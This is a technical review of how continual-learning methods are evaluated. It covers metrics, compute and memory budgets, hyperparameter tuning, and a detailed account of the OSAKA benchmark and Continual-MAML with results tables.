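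*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) objects that the usual scores combine damage to old skills with improvements that later learning brings to them. A model that loses 10 points on one old task and gains 10 on another has a backward transfer of zero. The paper proposes checking whether a learner's updates keep its predictions consistent, and proves that exact Bayesian updating never forgets in this sense.

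*KeepLoRA++* (2026) averages a task's accuracy from the moment the model learns it to the end of the stream, so the score also counts how well the model did before the final test. For the three-task accuracy matrix at the start of this report, this gives 0.76 for task 1, 0.74 for task 2 and 0.84 for task 3. The overall average is 0.78, compared with a final average accuracy of 0.72. The score misses the stability gap because the model is tested only at the end of each task.

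### What a learner should be judged on

Researchers choose different measures because they disagree about what continual learning is for. *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation* calls it unrealistic to reward a learner for keeping its performance on every task, particularly when computing power is limited. A learner that partly forgets a rare task can use the freed capacity for tasks it meets more often. On this view, a deployed learner should be judged by its performance on the data it encounters, which is what cumulative online accuracy measures. Ghunaim and colleagues likewise make online accuracy their main result and report retention on older photographs in an appendix.

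The opposing view is that a model must retain some skills even if the stream rarely tests them. De Lange and colleagues argue for worst-case scores in safety-critical uses, where a temporary failure can do real damage. They add that someone who controls part of the data could deliberately trigger a switch to make the model fail temporarily.

If one in 1,000 parts an inspection system sees has a dangerous defect, forgetting that defect completely lowers online accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A final average over 20 tasks weights each task equally, so if that defect is one of the tasks, forgetting it lowers the average by up to 5 percentage points. The drawback of equal weights is that forgetting a task that will never matter again lowers the average just as much.

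So the two sides disagree about two facts of the application: whether future data will resemble the test stream, and whether all errors are about equally serious. If both are true, online accuracy is the better guide. If either is false, a high online score can hide a serious loss.

Hammoud and colleagues question whether adaptation and retention conflict as much as this dispute assumes. A model that remembers the Eiffel Tower should recognize it in new weather or from a new angle, and in their tests the methods that retained more also tended to have higher near-future accuracy. The conflict is clearer in robot learning. *Physical AI* notes that on LIBERO, plain sequential fine-tuning can beat dedicated lifelong-learning methods on forward transfer while retaining less.

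According to *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, research called "lifelong" mostly emphasizes fast adaptation, and research called "continual" mostly emphasizes avoiding forgetting, but the name alone doesn't establish what a score measures.

Mundt, Lang and colleagues (2022) argue in *CLEVA-Compass* that no single list of goals suits every application. They offer a chart on which researchers mark what they measured and assumed, so readers can see whether two results are comparable.

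Some recent papers report the two goals side by side. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) gives average online accuracy as well as final accuracy, because final accuracy mixes skill on the current task with retention of earlier tasks. *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026) reports "Factory accuracy" for what a model knew before deployment and "Stream accuracy" for what it has learned since. With separate scores, an inspection company and a photo service could reasonably choose different methods from the same table.

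## Limits on computation and memory, and how methods are tuned

Methods differ widely in how much they store and how much they compute per image, but their scores don't reflect this. A test that limits neither favours the methods that use the most. Tuning also takes resources, which are rarely reported in the results.

### A baseline that ignores most of the stream

In *GDumb*, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020) argue that some common test settings oversimplify continual learning so much that they have little practical importance. Their evidence is a method, also called GDumb, that does no training until test time, when it trains a network from scratch on stored images alone. It fills a fixed memory as images arrive and keeps the classes balanced. When the memory is full and a new class appears, it drops images from the largest class to make room. With 500 slots, it holds 250 images per class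 after two classes have arrived and 50 per class after ten.

*FETCH* (2024), which adds image compression to GDumb, notes that GDumb still outperformed many earlier methods. In later work on random features, Prabhu and colleagues summarize the argument that methods need not minimize forgetting of images they no longer store, because training on the latest memory recovers all of the methods' performance. A method that performs worse than GDumb with the same amount of memory has gained nothing overall from training on the rest of the stream.

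GDumb needs little memory but a lot of computation. With 500 stored CIFAR-10 images, Prabhu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 28.4% after 8 passes over the memory, 43.9% after 128 passes and 47.5% after 512. Those 512 passes take 256,000 image presentations, about five times as many as one pass over the 50,000-image stream. GDumb also has to repeat this training for every test, so it suits a protocol with a single final test much better than one with frequent tests.

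### A stream that does not wait

Limiting computation can also favour simple methods. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023) limits the computation a method may use per step. According to Ghunaim and colleagues, simple methods based on experience replay outperformed most earlier methods in that test.

Ghunaim and colleagues go further and let the stream continue while a method trains. For each method, they calculate a ratio $k$, the number of arithmetic operations it needs for training divided by the number that experience replay needs. Experience replay keeps up with the stream by definition. A method with ratio $k$ finishes an update once every $k$ steps, skips the batches that arrive in between, and predicts their labels with an old version of its model. At $k = 6$, it trains on one batch in six.

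This test used CLOC, which has 712 possible locations. Every method started from a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and could store 40,000 images. At each step, replay trained on 128 new images and 128 stored ones. RWalk, from Chaudhry and colleagues' paper on forgetting, penalizes changes to important weights. PoLRS, a method developed for CLOC, trains three copies of the network to choose a learning rate. The table shows cumulative online accuracy in percent.

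| Method | Cost relative to replay | Online accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 1 | 20.27 |
| ER-ACE | 1 | 19.42 |
| LwF | 1.33 | 18.69 |
| RWalk | 2 | 16.07 |
| PoLRS | 3 | 13.59 |
| MIR | 2.5 | 11.89 |
| GSS | 6 | 9.10 |

Plain replay was more accurate than all six other methods, and the ranking of the seven was the same with memories of 10,000 and 20,000 images. Methods that required more computation were less accurate, except that MIR and PoLRS did not fit this order.

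Slow methods see fewer training images, which could explain why they perform worse than replay. Ghunaim and colleagues tested this by slowing replay down to match each rival, so that it skipped the same batches and took extra gradient steps on the ones it used. The slowed replay still beat every rival, though by smaller margins. The methods that need more computation trailed it by at most 3.5 points.

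They then slowed the stream until each method could train on all of it. RWalk beat plain replay, which had done better on the fast stream, but replay was using only half as much computation. When replay took enough extra training steps to match RWalk's computation, it beat all the other methods, including GSS by 17 points, MIR by 11 and PoLRS by 9.5. MIR and GSS did worse than replay even without the extra steps, so their slowness can't be the whole reason they lost.

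These results come from one dataset and one metric. On CLOC, a predictor from Hammoud and colleagues that ignores the image and repeats recent labels scored 17%, higher than four of the seven methods in the table. A method that updates late can only exploit older labels, so slow methods may score lower partly because labels repeat in the stream. The test also kept most methods at their published settings, but Ghunaim and colleagues retuned RWalk because its published penalty was 20 times weaker than the one that worked best on CLOC.

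### Nineteen methods with one pass over the data

The *LibContinual* experiments from December 2025 cover more methods and more kinds of limit. Li and colleagues first checked their code by running 19 methods with the methods' original settings. Most results came within about 2 points of the published ones, but ER-AML reached 18.1% against a published 24.3%. They then changed the number of passes over the data, how memory was counted, and the mix of classes within a task, each in a separate experiment, so the results don't show how the three changes would combine.

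In the first experiment, images arrived in batches of ten, and the learner saw each new image once. The table compares final accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 in this test with Li and colleagues' reproduction of the original results. It covers the methods they had reproduced on ten tasks of ten classes. InfLoRA trains small added matrices in directions chosen to avoid interfering with earlier tasks. MoE-Adapter4CL adds several small modules, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. WA and OCM are replay methods. WA rebalances the output layer between old and new classes, and OCM is designed for single-pass data.

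| Method | Original settings | Single pass |
|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 91.83 (1) | 88.14 (1) |
| InfLoRA | 86.54 (2) | 82.96 (2) |
| CODA-Prompt | 85.33 (3) | 81.73 (3) |
| DualPrompt | 83.22 (4) | 76.22 (6) |
| L2P | 82.85 (5) | 79.07 (5) |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | 78.91 (6) | 79.42 (4) |
| WA | 51.62 (7) | 9.52 (8) |
| OCM | 43.91 (8) | 41.20 (7) |
| EWC | 10.95 (9) | 5.27 (9) |

Kendall's tau between the columns is 0.78, and the top three methods kept their places. The first six methods all use large pre-trained networks and lost at most 7 points, because they have few weights left to train. WA, which trains a network from scratch, lost 42 points and fell from 8 points ahead of OCM to 32 behind it. The two columns come from separate runs that may differ in details such as memory size, but those differences are very unlikely to explain a change this large.

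The limit also reversed apparent progress among replay methods. LUCIR, BiC and WA came after iCaRL and were designed to correct the bias towards new classes that simple replay causes. With many passes, WA is clearly better than iCaRL. Cha and Cho measured final accuracies of 53.3% for WA and 40.5% for iCaRL on 100 ImageNet classes with published settings. With a single pass, iCaRL beat all three successors on all four of Li and colleagues' datasets. On CIFAR-100 it scored 16.2%, compared with 9.5% for WA, 6.5% for LUCIR and 6.0% for BiC. The best method trained from scratch was ER-ACE, which was designed for this kind of stream and scored 24.7%. Li and colleagues attribute the other methods' low accuracy to too little training. Settings chosen for many passes may also be wrong for a single pass.

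For the eight methods that build on a large pre-trained transformer, the choice of dataset affected the ranking more than the single pass did. Kendall's tau between their single-pass rankings on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R is only 0.07. MoE-Adapter4CL came fifth on CIFAR-100 and first on ImageNet-R, where it scored 86.6%. RAPF, which tunes a small adapter and uses text descriptions to separate similar classes, rose from last to second. These two start from CLIP, while the other six start from a vision transformer trained on images alone. CLIP's features may suit ImageNet-R better, in which case the ranking reflects the starting networks more than the methods.

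### Counting images, features and networks in megabytes

Papers usually compare replay methods at an equal number of stored images, but this doesn't work for methods that store something else. Li and colleagues instead convert everything a method stores into megabytes, whether images, features, copies of the network, added modules or prompts.

In their iCaRL example, a CIFAR image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ one-byte values, so 2,000 images take 6.1 MB. The network has 472,756 four-byte weights, so the saved copy that iCaRL uses for distillation takes 1.9 MB. They also count 1.9 MB for the working network, for a total of 9.9 MB, although their stated rule is to leave the working network out.

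For methods trained from scratch, accuracy rose with the size of the image memory. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's accuracy rose from about 35% at 4 MB to 91.4% at 100 MB, while WA reached 82.3% with nearly the same amount of memory. But the CIFAR-10 training set takes up only 154 MB, so a learner with 100 MB can keep more than 60% of it, which is close to joint training.

Pre-trained methods needed much less memory. On CIFAR-100, RanPAC reached 90.6% accuracy with 16 MB and CODA-Prompt reached 83.8% with 15.7 MB. On TinyImageNet, raising RanPAC's budget from 16 to 439 MB improved its accuracy only from 88.3% to 89.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that for these methods the quality and structure of what is stored matter far more than the amount.

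Two problems weaken that conclusion. Li and colleagues' other main example is L2P, which they say uses over 440 MB and still does worse than CODA-Prompt, but their appendix lists 0.49 MB for L2P. The budget also excludes the pre-trained network, because they say methods with different networks could not otherwise be compared fairly. A standard vision transformer of the kind these methods use has about 86 million weights and takes up roughly 340 MB, compared with 1.9 MB for iCaRL's network. On a device with 100 MB available, the pre-trained methods would not run without compression, so replay would rank first.

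### Tasks with classes from different domains

The third experiment uses 5-datasets, whose collections have ten classes each: CIFAR-10, MNIST, clothing, house numbers and letters in various typefaces. In the usual version, each task is one collection. In the mixed version, Li and colleagues pooled all 50 classes and shuffled them before dividing them into tasks, so one task may contain the digit 7, dogs and aeroplanes. The table shows final accuracy in percent for nine of the 20 methods in the comparison, with their ranks among the 20. (The library's total of 19 counts ER-AML and ER-ACE as one.)

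| Method | One collection per task | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RAPF | 87.88 (1) | 80.40 (4) |
| RanPAC | 87.10 (2) | 58.02 (11) |
| ER-ACE | 85.85 (3) | 82.69 (1) |
| InfLoRA | 83.67 (6) | 57.13 (12) |
| iCaRL | 81.18 (8) | 81.79 (2) |
| DualPrompt | 73.53 (9) | 52.81 (16) |
| L2P | 64.69 (14) | 47.59 (18) |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | 52.94 (17) | 76.78 (6) |
| LwF | 39.79 (19) | 54.86 (14) |

Across all 20 methods, 50 of the 190 pairs changed order, for a Kendall's tau of 0.47. The winner changed too, but ER-ACE leads RAPF by only 2.3 points in the mixed version, and RAPF's results varied by 1.6 points between runs. RanPAC fell 29 points and InfLoRA 27, much more than their results varied between runs. Plain and modified replay held up best, and five of the six highest scores on mixed tasks came from RAPF or methods that replay stored images.

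Li and colleagues think prompt methods rely on what the classes in a task have in common. When a task has no common theme, a prompt trained on it is a poor compromise. The router in MoE-Adapter4CL can instead send dogs and digits to different experts, which may be why its accuracy rose by 24 points.

Their explanation for RanPAC's drop is less convincing. They suggest that its fixed random projection does not separate very different classes within one task well. But a fixed projection gives an image the same features however the classes are grouped, and the final test covers the same 50 classes in both versions. RanPAC can also tune small parts of the network on the first task, and the result depends on which classes come first. An experiment that skipped this tuning would show whether it caused the drop.

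### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

Most papers choose a method's settings by running the whole stream many times, keeping the settings that score best, and then reporting results on the same stream. Cha and Cho list several well-known papers that chose settings directly on the test images. A deployed learner sees its stream only once, so nobody can tune it this way.

Cha and Cho evaluate each method in two phases. In the first, they draw 30 random combinations of settings, including general ones such as learning rate and batch size and those specific to the method. They train with each combination on five class orders and keep the combination with the best balance of final and average incremental accuracy. In the second phase, they apply the chosen settings unchanged to a stream with the same layout (the number of tasks and classes per task) but different data. Tuning one method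 for one layout takes 150 training runs, and the whole study took more than 8,000.

The comparison of networks trained from scratch covered nine methods. Three of them, FOSTER, MEMO and BEEF, are successors to DER, which grows the network for each task. Their papers reported small gains over DER. The table shows results for six methods on ten tasks of ten ImageNet classes each, with ranks among the eight methods that trained successfully. BEEF is missing because its training loss became undefined for some random seeds, even with its original settings.

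| Method | Average, tuning classes | Average, new classes | Final, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 72.93 (1) | 77.12 (1) | 70.23 (1) |
| FOSTER | 71.99 (2) | 68.41 (6) | 61.46 (3) |
| MEMO | 71.25 (3) | 71.35 (5) | 61.94 (2) |
| WA | 69.54 (4) | 72.93 (2) | 59.89 (4) |
| PODNet | 68.74 (5) | 71.76 (4) | 57.48 (6) |
| BiC | 67.31 (6) | 71.81 (3) | 58.77 (5) |

Cha and Cho conclude that the newest methods do significantly worse on unseen data than older ones such as WA, BiC and PODNet, but this depends on how accuracy is measured. On average incremental accuracy, FOSTER dropped from second to sixth, while MEMO's fall to fifth is within the variation between runs. On final accuracy, both newer methods stayed ahead of all three older ones on the new classes.

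FOSTER and MEMO lost to DER more consistently, but new data didn't cause this, because DER already led both on the tuning classes, with published settings and after tuning. DER also beat them in nearly all the other tests, with one narrow loss to FOSTER. BEEF did lose a lead over DER when the data changed. In the six-task test, which starts with a large first task, BEEF's final accuracy was 2.5 points above DER's on the tuning classes but 0.7 points below it on new ones. MEMO was the most sensitive to a change of dataset. With settings tuned on CIFAR images, it scored 51.4% on six tasks of ImageNet images, 13 points behind PODNet.

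Because DER's network keeps growing, its lead might shrink or disappear under a fixed memory budget.

Cha and Cho tested six methods for pre-trained models on the same half of ImageNet-R, once with settings tuned on the other half and once with settings tuned on CUB-200's bird photographs. Only the tuning data differ between the columns below, which makes this a cleaner test of what tuning does. EASE, the newest of the six, adds a small adapter to the network for each task. APER is the first-task method of Zhou and colleagues, which Cha and Cho call by its earlier name, Adam. The scores are final accuracy in percent on ten tasks.

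| Method | Tuned on ImageNet-R | Tuned on birds |
|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 80.70 | 80.40 |
| EASE | 78.33 | 63.36 |
| APER | 72.84 | 72.73 |
| CODA-Prompt | 72.17 | 70.35 |
| L2P | 70.35 | 70.11 |
| DualPrompt | 69.97 | 68.29 |

EASE fell from second place to last place, which lowered tau to 0.47, while every other method lost 2 points or less. The stream and the test images stayed the same, so EASE's place in this ranking depends on how well the experimenter can guess what the data will look like.

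RanPAC came first in most of the comparisons but sometimes failed badly. With settings tuned on ImageNet-R, its final accuracy on 20 tasks of ImageNet-A averaged 38.5% with a standard deviation of 31 points across the five class orders, while APER averaged 53.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A table with only average scores from easier tests would not show that risk.

Cha and Cho's protocol still assumes that the experimenter knows the number of tasks and the number of classes in each. They defend this as realistic because some things about a deployment are usually predictable, but they leave streams with unknown layouts to future work. They also tested only learners that can pass over each task's data many times. Ghunaim and colleagues instead reserved the first 5% of the CLOC stream for choosing settings. This needs no second dataset, but the settings can go out of date as the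 stream changes.

### How many layers to train

Rankings can depend on choices that don't look like settings, such as how much of the network may change during training. Iordache and colleagues (2026) varied this in a ResNet-18, which has eight blocks of layers. They trained only the last one, two, three or six blocks, or all eight, and froze the rest at their random starting weights. They compared online EWC, LwF, SI, GEM and a method they call DER on five datasets, using the same 11 task orders for every combination.

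Let $L$ be the loss on the new task, $\Omega$ the term that a method adds to protect old tasks, and $P$ an operation that sets the gradient to zero for every frozen weight. A training step is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, P\left(\nabla L + \lambda \nabla \Omega\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size and $\lambda$ for the strength of the protection. Freezing layers removes part of both gradients. It can therefore change whether they pull in the same direction or against each other, and since each method has its own $\Omega$, the effect differs between methods.

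The table shows final average accuracy in percent on Split CIFAR-100, with ten tasks of ten classes and the task named at test time.

| Method | Last block | Last 3 blocks | All 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 63 | 75 | 80 |
| LwF | 62 | 75 | 80 |
| SI | 57 | 62 | 63 |
| Online EWC | 52 | 62 | 65 |
| GEM | 52 | 57 | 71 |

GEM trailed SI by 5 points when only the last block was trainable and led it by 8 when the whole network was. The standard deviations are below 2 points, so noise does not explain the reversal. DER and LwF stayed at the top of the table, tied or nearly tied, at every depth.

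Iordache and colleagues computed Kendall's tau between the rankings at every pair of depths and averaged it over the task orders. The mean ranged from 0.49 on Fashion MNIST, where two depths ordered about 75% of method pairs the same way, to 0.79 (about 90% of pairs) on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. The shallowest and deepest settings disagreed most.

The low tau for Fashion MNIST is weaker evidence than it looks. Methods often scored within 1 or 2 points of each other on that dataset, while results varied by up to 8 points between task orders. Near-ties lower tau even when depth has no effect, and Iordache and colleagues don't report how well two runs at the same depth agree. The GEM result on CIFAR-100 is better evidence that depth matters.

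They acknowledge that they kept the same learning rate and penalty strengths at every depth, so some changes in rank may come from settings that suit some depths better than others. Cha and Cho's results for EASE show how large this effect can be. Every test was task-incremental and the frozen layers had random weights, so the results may not carry over to class-incremental learning or to pre-trained networks.

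It is also unclear which method finished first, because two methods share the abbreviation DER. Iordache and colleagues cite DER as the growing network that Cha and Cho tested, but later explain its behaviour by the replay of stored network outputs, which belongs to the other DER, the predecessor of DER++. The two methods respond differently to frozen layers, so DER's results can't be assigned to either with confidence. The comparison also has no naive fine-tuning baseline, so we can't tell how much protection any of the five methods gave at a particular depth.

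## OSAKA, a test that combines the five features

Most of the experiments so far changed one or two test conditions and kept the rest fixed. *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation (OSAKA)* (Caccia, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2020) instead introduced a benchmark that combines returning tasks, hidden switches, pre-training and out-of-distribution tasks. One of its examples is a robot that trains in a factory and then works in people's homes, where it has to adapt to new surroundings and even learn new tasks.

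### How the stream works

During pre-training, the learner practises on tasks drawn at random from one source. During deployment, every step has the same four parts:

1. A random draw decides whether the current task continues. It continues with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise gives way to another task.
2. The learner receives a small batch of images from the current task.
3. It predicts their labels, and the test records its accuracy.
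4. It receives the correct labels and may update itself in any way.

A visit to a task therefore lasts $1/(1-\alpha)$ steps on average. Caccia and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.98$, which gives visits of 50 steps, and $\alpha = 0.90$, which gives visits of 10. Over 10,000 steps the learner makes about 200 visits in the first setting and 1,000 in the second.

OSAKA measures cumulative online accuracy and has no separate forgetting score, so forgetting an old task lowers the score only while the learner is recovering it.

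As in He and colleagues' tests, the same image can need different labels in different tasks, so on the first batch after a switch the learner can only guess. If each task has $K$ classes, the best achievable score is about

$$A_{\max} = \alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes, this gives 98.2% at $\alpha = 0.98$ and 91.0% at $\alpha = 0.90$. A learner near the ceiling at $\alpha = 0.98$ must therefore lose about 7 points at $\alpha = 0.90$.

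The test that came with MOCA, a 2019 method for streams with hidden switches, already allowed pre-training. But its later tasks came from the same dataset as the earlier ones, and the learner knew all the classes from the start.

### Three versions of the test

Caccia and colleagues built three streams from image datasets.

| Stream | Pre-training | New in deployment | One batch |
|---|---|---|---|
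| Omniglot | 1,000 classes of handwritten characters | The remaining characters, MNIST digits, and clothing | 10 classes, 1 image each |
| Synbols | Characters on random backgrounds | A new alphabet, and recognizing fonts | 4 classes, 4 images each |
| Tiered-ImageNet | Photographs from 20 broad categories | Photographs from 14 other categories, in two groups | Not stated |

In the first two streams, half of the visits go to the pre-training source and a quarter to each new one. The Tiered-ImageNet stream lasts 20,000 steps, and half of its visits go to the group of categories that Caccia and colleagues treat as out-of-distribution.

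Unlike the other additions, font recognition uses the same kind of images as pre-training, but the learner has to name the font instead of the character. In the terms of the earlier section on shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes and $P(x)$ does not.

Revisits in OSAKA usually return to a familiar source of tasks, not an identical task. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten classes out of 1,000, so the same ten will almost never come back unless the experimenter reuses a fixed list.

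### The methods in the comparison

Most of the methods build on MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML looks for starting weights $\phi$ from which a few gradient steps on a few examples are enough to learn a new task. For each practice task $i$, it adapts a copy of the starting weights on part of the examples and tests the result on the rest. It then changes the starting weights so that the adapted copies would have done better:

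$$\theta_i = \phi - a\,\nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\phi), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\nabla_\phi \sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}(\theta_i)$$

Here $a$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The weights $\phi$ are called slow weights, and the adapted weights $\theta_i$ are called fast weights. With one example of each of five new Mini-ImageNet classes, MAML reached 48.7% accuracy, compared with 28.9% for ordinary fine-tuning.

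| Method | Pre-trained? | What it does in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Online Adam | No | Ordinary training on each batch |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Ordinary training on each batch |
| MAML | Yes | Adapts all layers, always starting from the same slow weights |
| ANIL | Yes | Like MAML, but adapts only the output layer |
| BGD | No | Trains with Bayesian gradient descent, a regularization method |
| MetaBGD | No | Adapts fast weights and protects the slow ones with BGD |
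| MetaCOG | No | Like MetaBGD, with a learned mask on each weight |

MetaBGD and MetaCOG come from He and colleagues' work on faster remembering. BGD needs about five times the computation of plain gradient descent. All the methods use the same small network with four convolutional layers.

### How Continual-MAML works

Caccia and colleagues also proposed a method of their own, Continual-MAML. It pre-trains exactly as MAML does, except that it learns the adaptation step size too. Unlike MAML, it goes on changing the slow weights in deployment. When the labels for a new batch arrive, it takes these steps:

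1. It measures the loss of its current fast weights on the batch.
2. It adapts a fresh copy of the slow weights to the same batch and measures that copy's loss.
3. It subtracts the second loss from the first. If the difference is below a threshold $\gamma$, it assumes that the task has continued. It trains the fast weights further and adds the batch to a buffer.
4. Otherwise, it assumes that the task has changed. It updates the slow weights with the data in the buffer, empties the buffer, and restarts the fast weights from the slow ones.

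Suppose $\gamma$ is 1. In the middle of a task, the current weights might have a loss of 0.4 and the fresh copy 0.6, so the difference is −0.2 and training continues. After a switch, the current weights might have a loss of 2.9 while the fresh copy's is still 0.6. The difference is then 2.3, which exceeds $\gamma$, so the method detects a new task. A threshold of zero would produce false alarms because the fresh copy has the advantage of having trained on the batch used to test it.

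Step 4 uses the MAML update again to change the slow weights. The method adapts the slow weights to one part of the buffer, measures the loss on another part, and changes the slow weights to reduce that loss. It updates the slow weights on a task only after the task ends. If the detector misses a switch, the buffer contains data from two tasks, and the update combines their gradients, which may conflict.

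Caccia and colleagues call step 3 the *prolonged adaptation phase*. Without it, the fast weights restart from the slow ones at every batch, so a 50-step visit helps little more than a 10-step visit.

The other addition is *update modulation*, which multiplies the slow step size by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the loss. A familiar task produces a low loss, so it changes the slow weights much less than an unfamiliar one does. A setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the modulation, but the main text and the appendix are inconsistent about whether a high $\lambda$ means more updating or less.

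On Synbols at $\alpha = 0.98$, a well-chosen $\gamma$ gave the switch detector nearly perfect precision and recall. Caccia and colleagues did not report these measures at $\alpha = 0.90$, where the detector has fewer batches of each task to learn from.

### The ranking at two switching rates

The table gives cumulative online accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 runs. Continual-MAML appears with all its additions. On Omniglot it runs without pre-training; Caccia and colleagues found that pre-training did not help there.

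| Method | Omniglot, 0.98 | Omniglot, 0.90 | Synbols, 0.98 | Synbols, 0.90 | Tiered-ImageNet, 0.98 | Tiered-ImageNet, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Adam | 73.9 | 23.8 | 59.6 | 27.5 | 44.5 | 22.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 72.7 | 22.1 | 64.0 | 26.6 | 44.6 | 22.6 |
| BGD | 87.8 | 63.4 | 68.3 | 33.9 | 54.8 | 27.7 |
| MetaCOG | 88.0 | 63.6 | 68.3 | 34.6 | 55.2 | 24.5 |
| MetaBGD | 91.1 | 74.8 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 55.9 | 46.8 |
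| ANIL | 75.3 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 62.4 | 58.1 |
| MAML | 84.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| Continual-MAML | 92.8 | 83.3 | 86.3 | 76.3 | 69.1 | 53.4 |

More frequent switches lowered most scores, but by different amounts. On Omniglot, MAML lost 9 points, close to the unavoidable loss of 7, while BGD lost 24 and online Adam 50.

These unequal losses changed the ranking. On Omniglot, BGD beat MAML by 3.3 points at $\alpha = 0.98$ but trailed it by 12.1 at 0.90. Kendall's tau between the two Omniglot rankings of the seven baselines is 0.52. On Synbols, BGD nearly matched MAML at 0.98 (68.3 against 71.2) but fell far behind at 0.90 (33.9 against 69.3), and MetaBGD went from leading MAML by 1.3 points to trailing it by 9.0. Most standard deviations are between 0.5 and 3 points, so noise cannot explain the larger changes.

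MAML and ANIL always restart from slow weights that suit quick adaptation, so they need only one batch of a new task to start adapting. Online Adam and BGD start each new task with the previous task's weights and have to train away from them. Fifty steps are often enough for this, but ten are not.

Full Continual-MAML ranked first in five of the six columns. On Tiered-ImageNet at 0.90, it lost to MAML by 7.0 points and to ANIL by 4.7. The caption of the paper's Tiered-ImageNet table swaps the labels, describing $\alpha = 0.98$ as the more non-stationary setting. Because $\alpha$ is the probability of staying in a task, 0.98 is the more stationary one. On this dataset, Continual-MAML won when tasks lasted longer and lost when they changed quickly.

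BGD's protection against forgetting helped learners that recover slowly but mostly hurt one that already recovers fast. BGD beat online Adam in all six columns, by 5 to 40 points. But when Caccia and colleagues removed BGD from MetaBGD, leaving Continual-MAML without pre-training or additions, accuracy rose in five of the six columns, by up to 8 points, and computation fell by 80%.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks in one stream

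The Synbols scores can be split by type of task. The first three columns are for $\alpha = 0.98$.

| Method | Familiar alphabet | New alphabet | Fonts | Fonts, $\alpha = 0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Adam | 63.7 | 59.5 | 50.7 | 26.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 63.0 | 52.9 | 26.1 |
| BGD | 73.6 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 30.3 |
| MetaCOG | 73.6 | 69.6 | 56.8 | 30.5 |
| MetaBGD | 77.8 | 73.6 | 58.8 | 47.8 |
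| ANIL | 91.3 | 59.0 | 33.2 | 35.1 |
| MAML | 90.3 | 65.7 | 37.9 | 40.4 |
| Continual-MAML | 93.4 | 86.7 | 72.0 | 58.5 |

At $\alpha = 0.98$, ANIL and MAML were far ahead of the other baselines on the familiar alphabet. On fonts they were behind all of them, including online Adam, which had no pre-training. Guessing would score 25%, so ANIL learned almost nothing about fonts. Its hidden layers had learned to tell characters apart regardless of font, and it can change only its output layer in deployment. Of the 21 pairs of baselines, 11 swap order between the familiar alphabet and fonts, 9 keep it, and one is tied on the familiar alphabet, which gives a Kendall's tau of about −0.10.

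At $\alpha = 0.90$, MAML and ANIL beat online Adam on fonts too. Their scores rose by only 2 or 3 points, but online Adam's fell by 24.

The overall ranking therefore depends on how often each type of task appears. At $\alpha = 0.98$, half of the visits go to the familiar alphabet, and MAML leads BGD by 3 points. Let $w$ be the share of familiar visits, with the rest split evenly between the other two types. If the scores for each type stayed the same, MAML would score $90.3w + 51.8(1-w)$ and BGD $73.6w + 62.9(1-w)$. These are equal at $w = 0.40$, and BGD would score higher below that. In practice, BGD's scores for each type would change somewhat, because it trains on the whole stream.

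The same limitation appears on Omniglot, where the accuracy of MAML and ANIL did not improve as the stream went on. According to Caccia and colleagues, only Continual-MAML improved on digits and clothing while keeping its accuracy on the original characters.

### Which additions help

Caccia and colleagues added the parts of Continual-MAML one at a time. The table shows how much each part changed the score, in percentage points.

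| Part added | Synbols, 0.98 | Synbols, 0.90 | Tiered-ImageNet, 0.98 | Tiered-ImageNet, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | +4.0 | +12.1 | −2.3 | +4.1 |
| Update modulation | −3.6 | −0.5 | +7.6 | +1.9 |
| Prolonged adaptation | +11.5 | +3.5 | +2.4 | −6.3 |

None of the three parts helped in every column. They were always added in the same order, so each part's measured effect depends on the parts already in place. The effect of update modulation on Synbols is also uncertain because it lowered the score in the table, whereas every value of $\lambda$ improved on plain Continual-MAML in an appendix analysis on the same stream.

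Prolonged adaptation explains why Continual-MAML lost to MAML on Tiered-ImageNet at $\alpha = 0.90$. Adding it lowered Continual-MAML's score from 59.7 to 53.4 and raised the standard deviation over runs from 0.3 to 6.4. Without prolonged adaptation, Continual-MAML was less than a point behind MAML's 60.4 and was ahead on the out-of-distribution categories (59.9 against 58.0).

A reviewer found it strange that MAML won in the setting with more switches. Caccia and colleagues replied in their appendix that Continual-MAML has to detect switches correctly to avoid mixing gradients from different tasks. They added that changing the slow weights helps less when the new tasks are close to the pre-training ones, as in Tiered-ImageNet. The 6.4-point spread fits the first explanation, since a detector that works in some runs and fails in others would produce it. But they measured the detector's accuracy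 only on Synbols.

MAML scored 1.1 points higher on Tiered-ImageNet at 0.90 than at 0.98, although there were five times as many switches at 0.90. The random search may have found better settings for 0.90, so small gaps in these tables deserve little weight.

### Comparisons that are missing

Caccia and colleagues argue that the features should be combined because less realistic tests overrate some methods. Their results support this for MAML and ANIL. The slow weights of both methods never change in deployment, so their accuracy on the familiar alphabet hardly depends on what else the stream contains. ANIL would have scored about 91% on a stream with only that alphabet and ranked first among the baselines, but it came third with new tasks in the stream.

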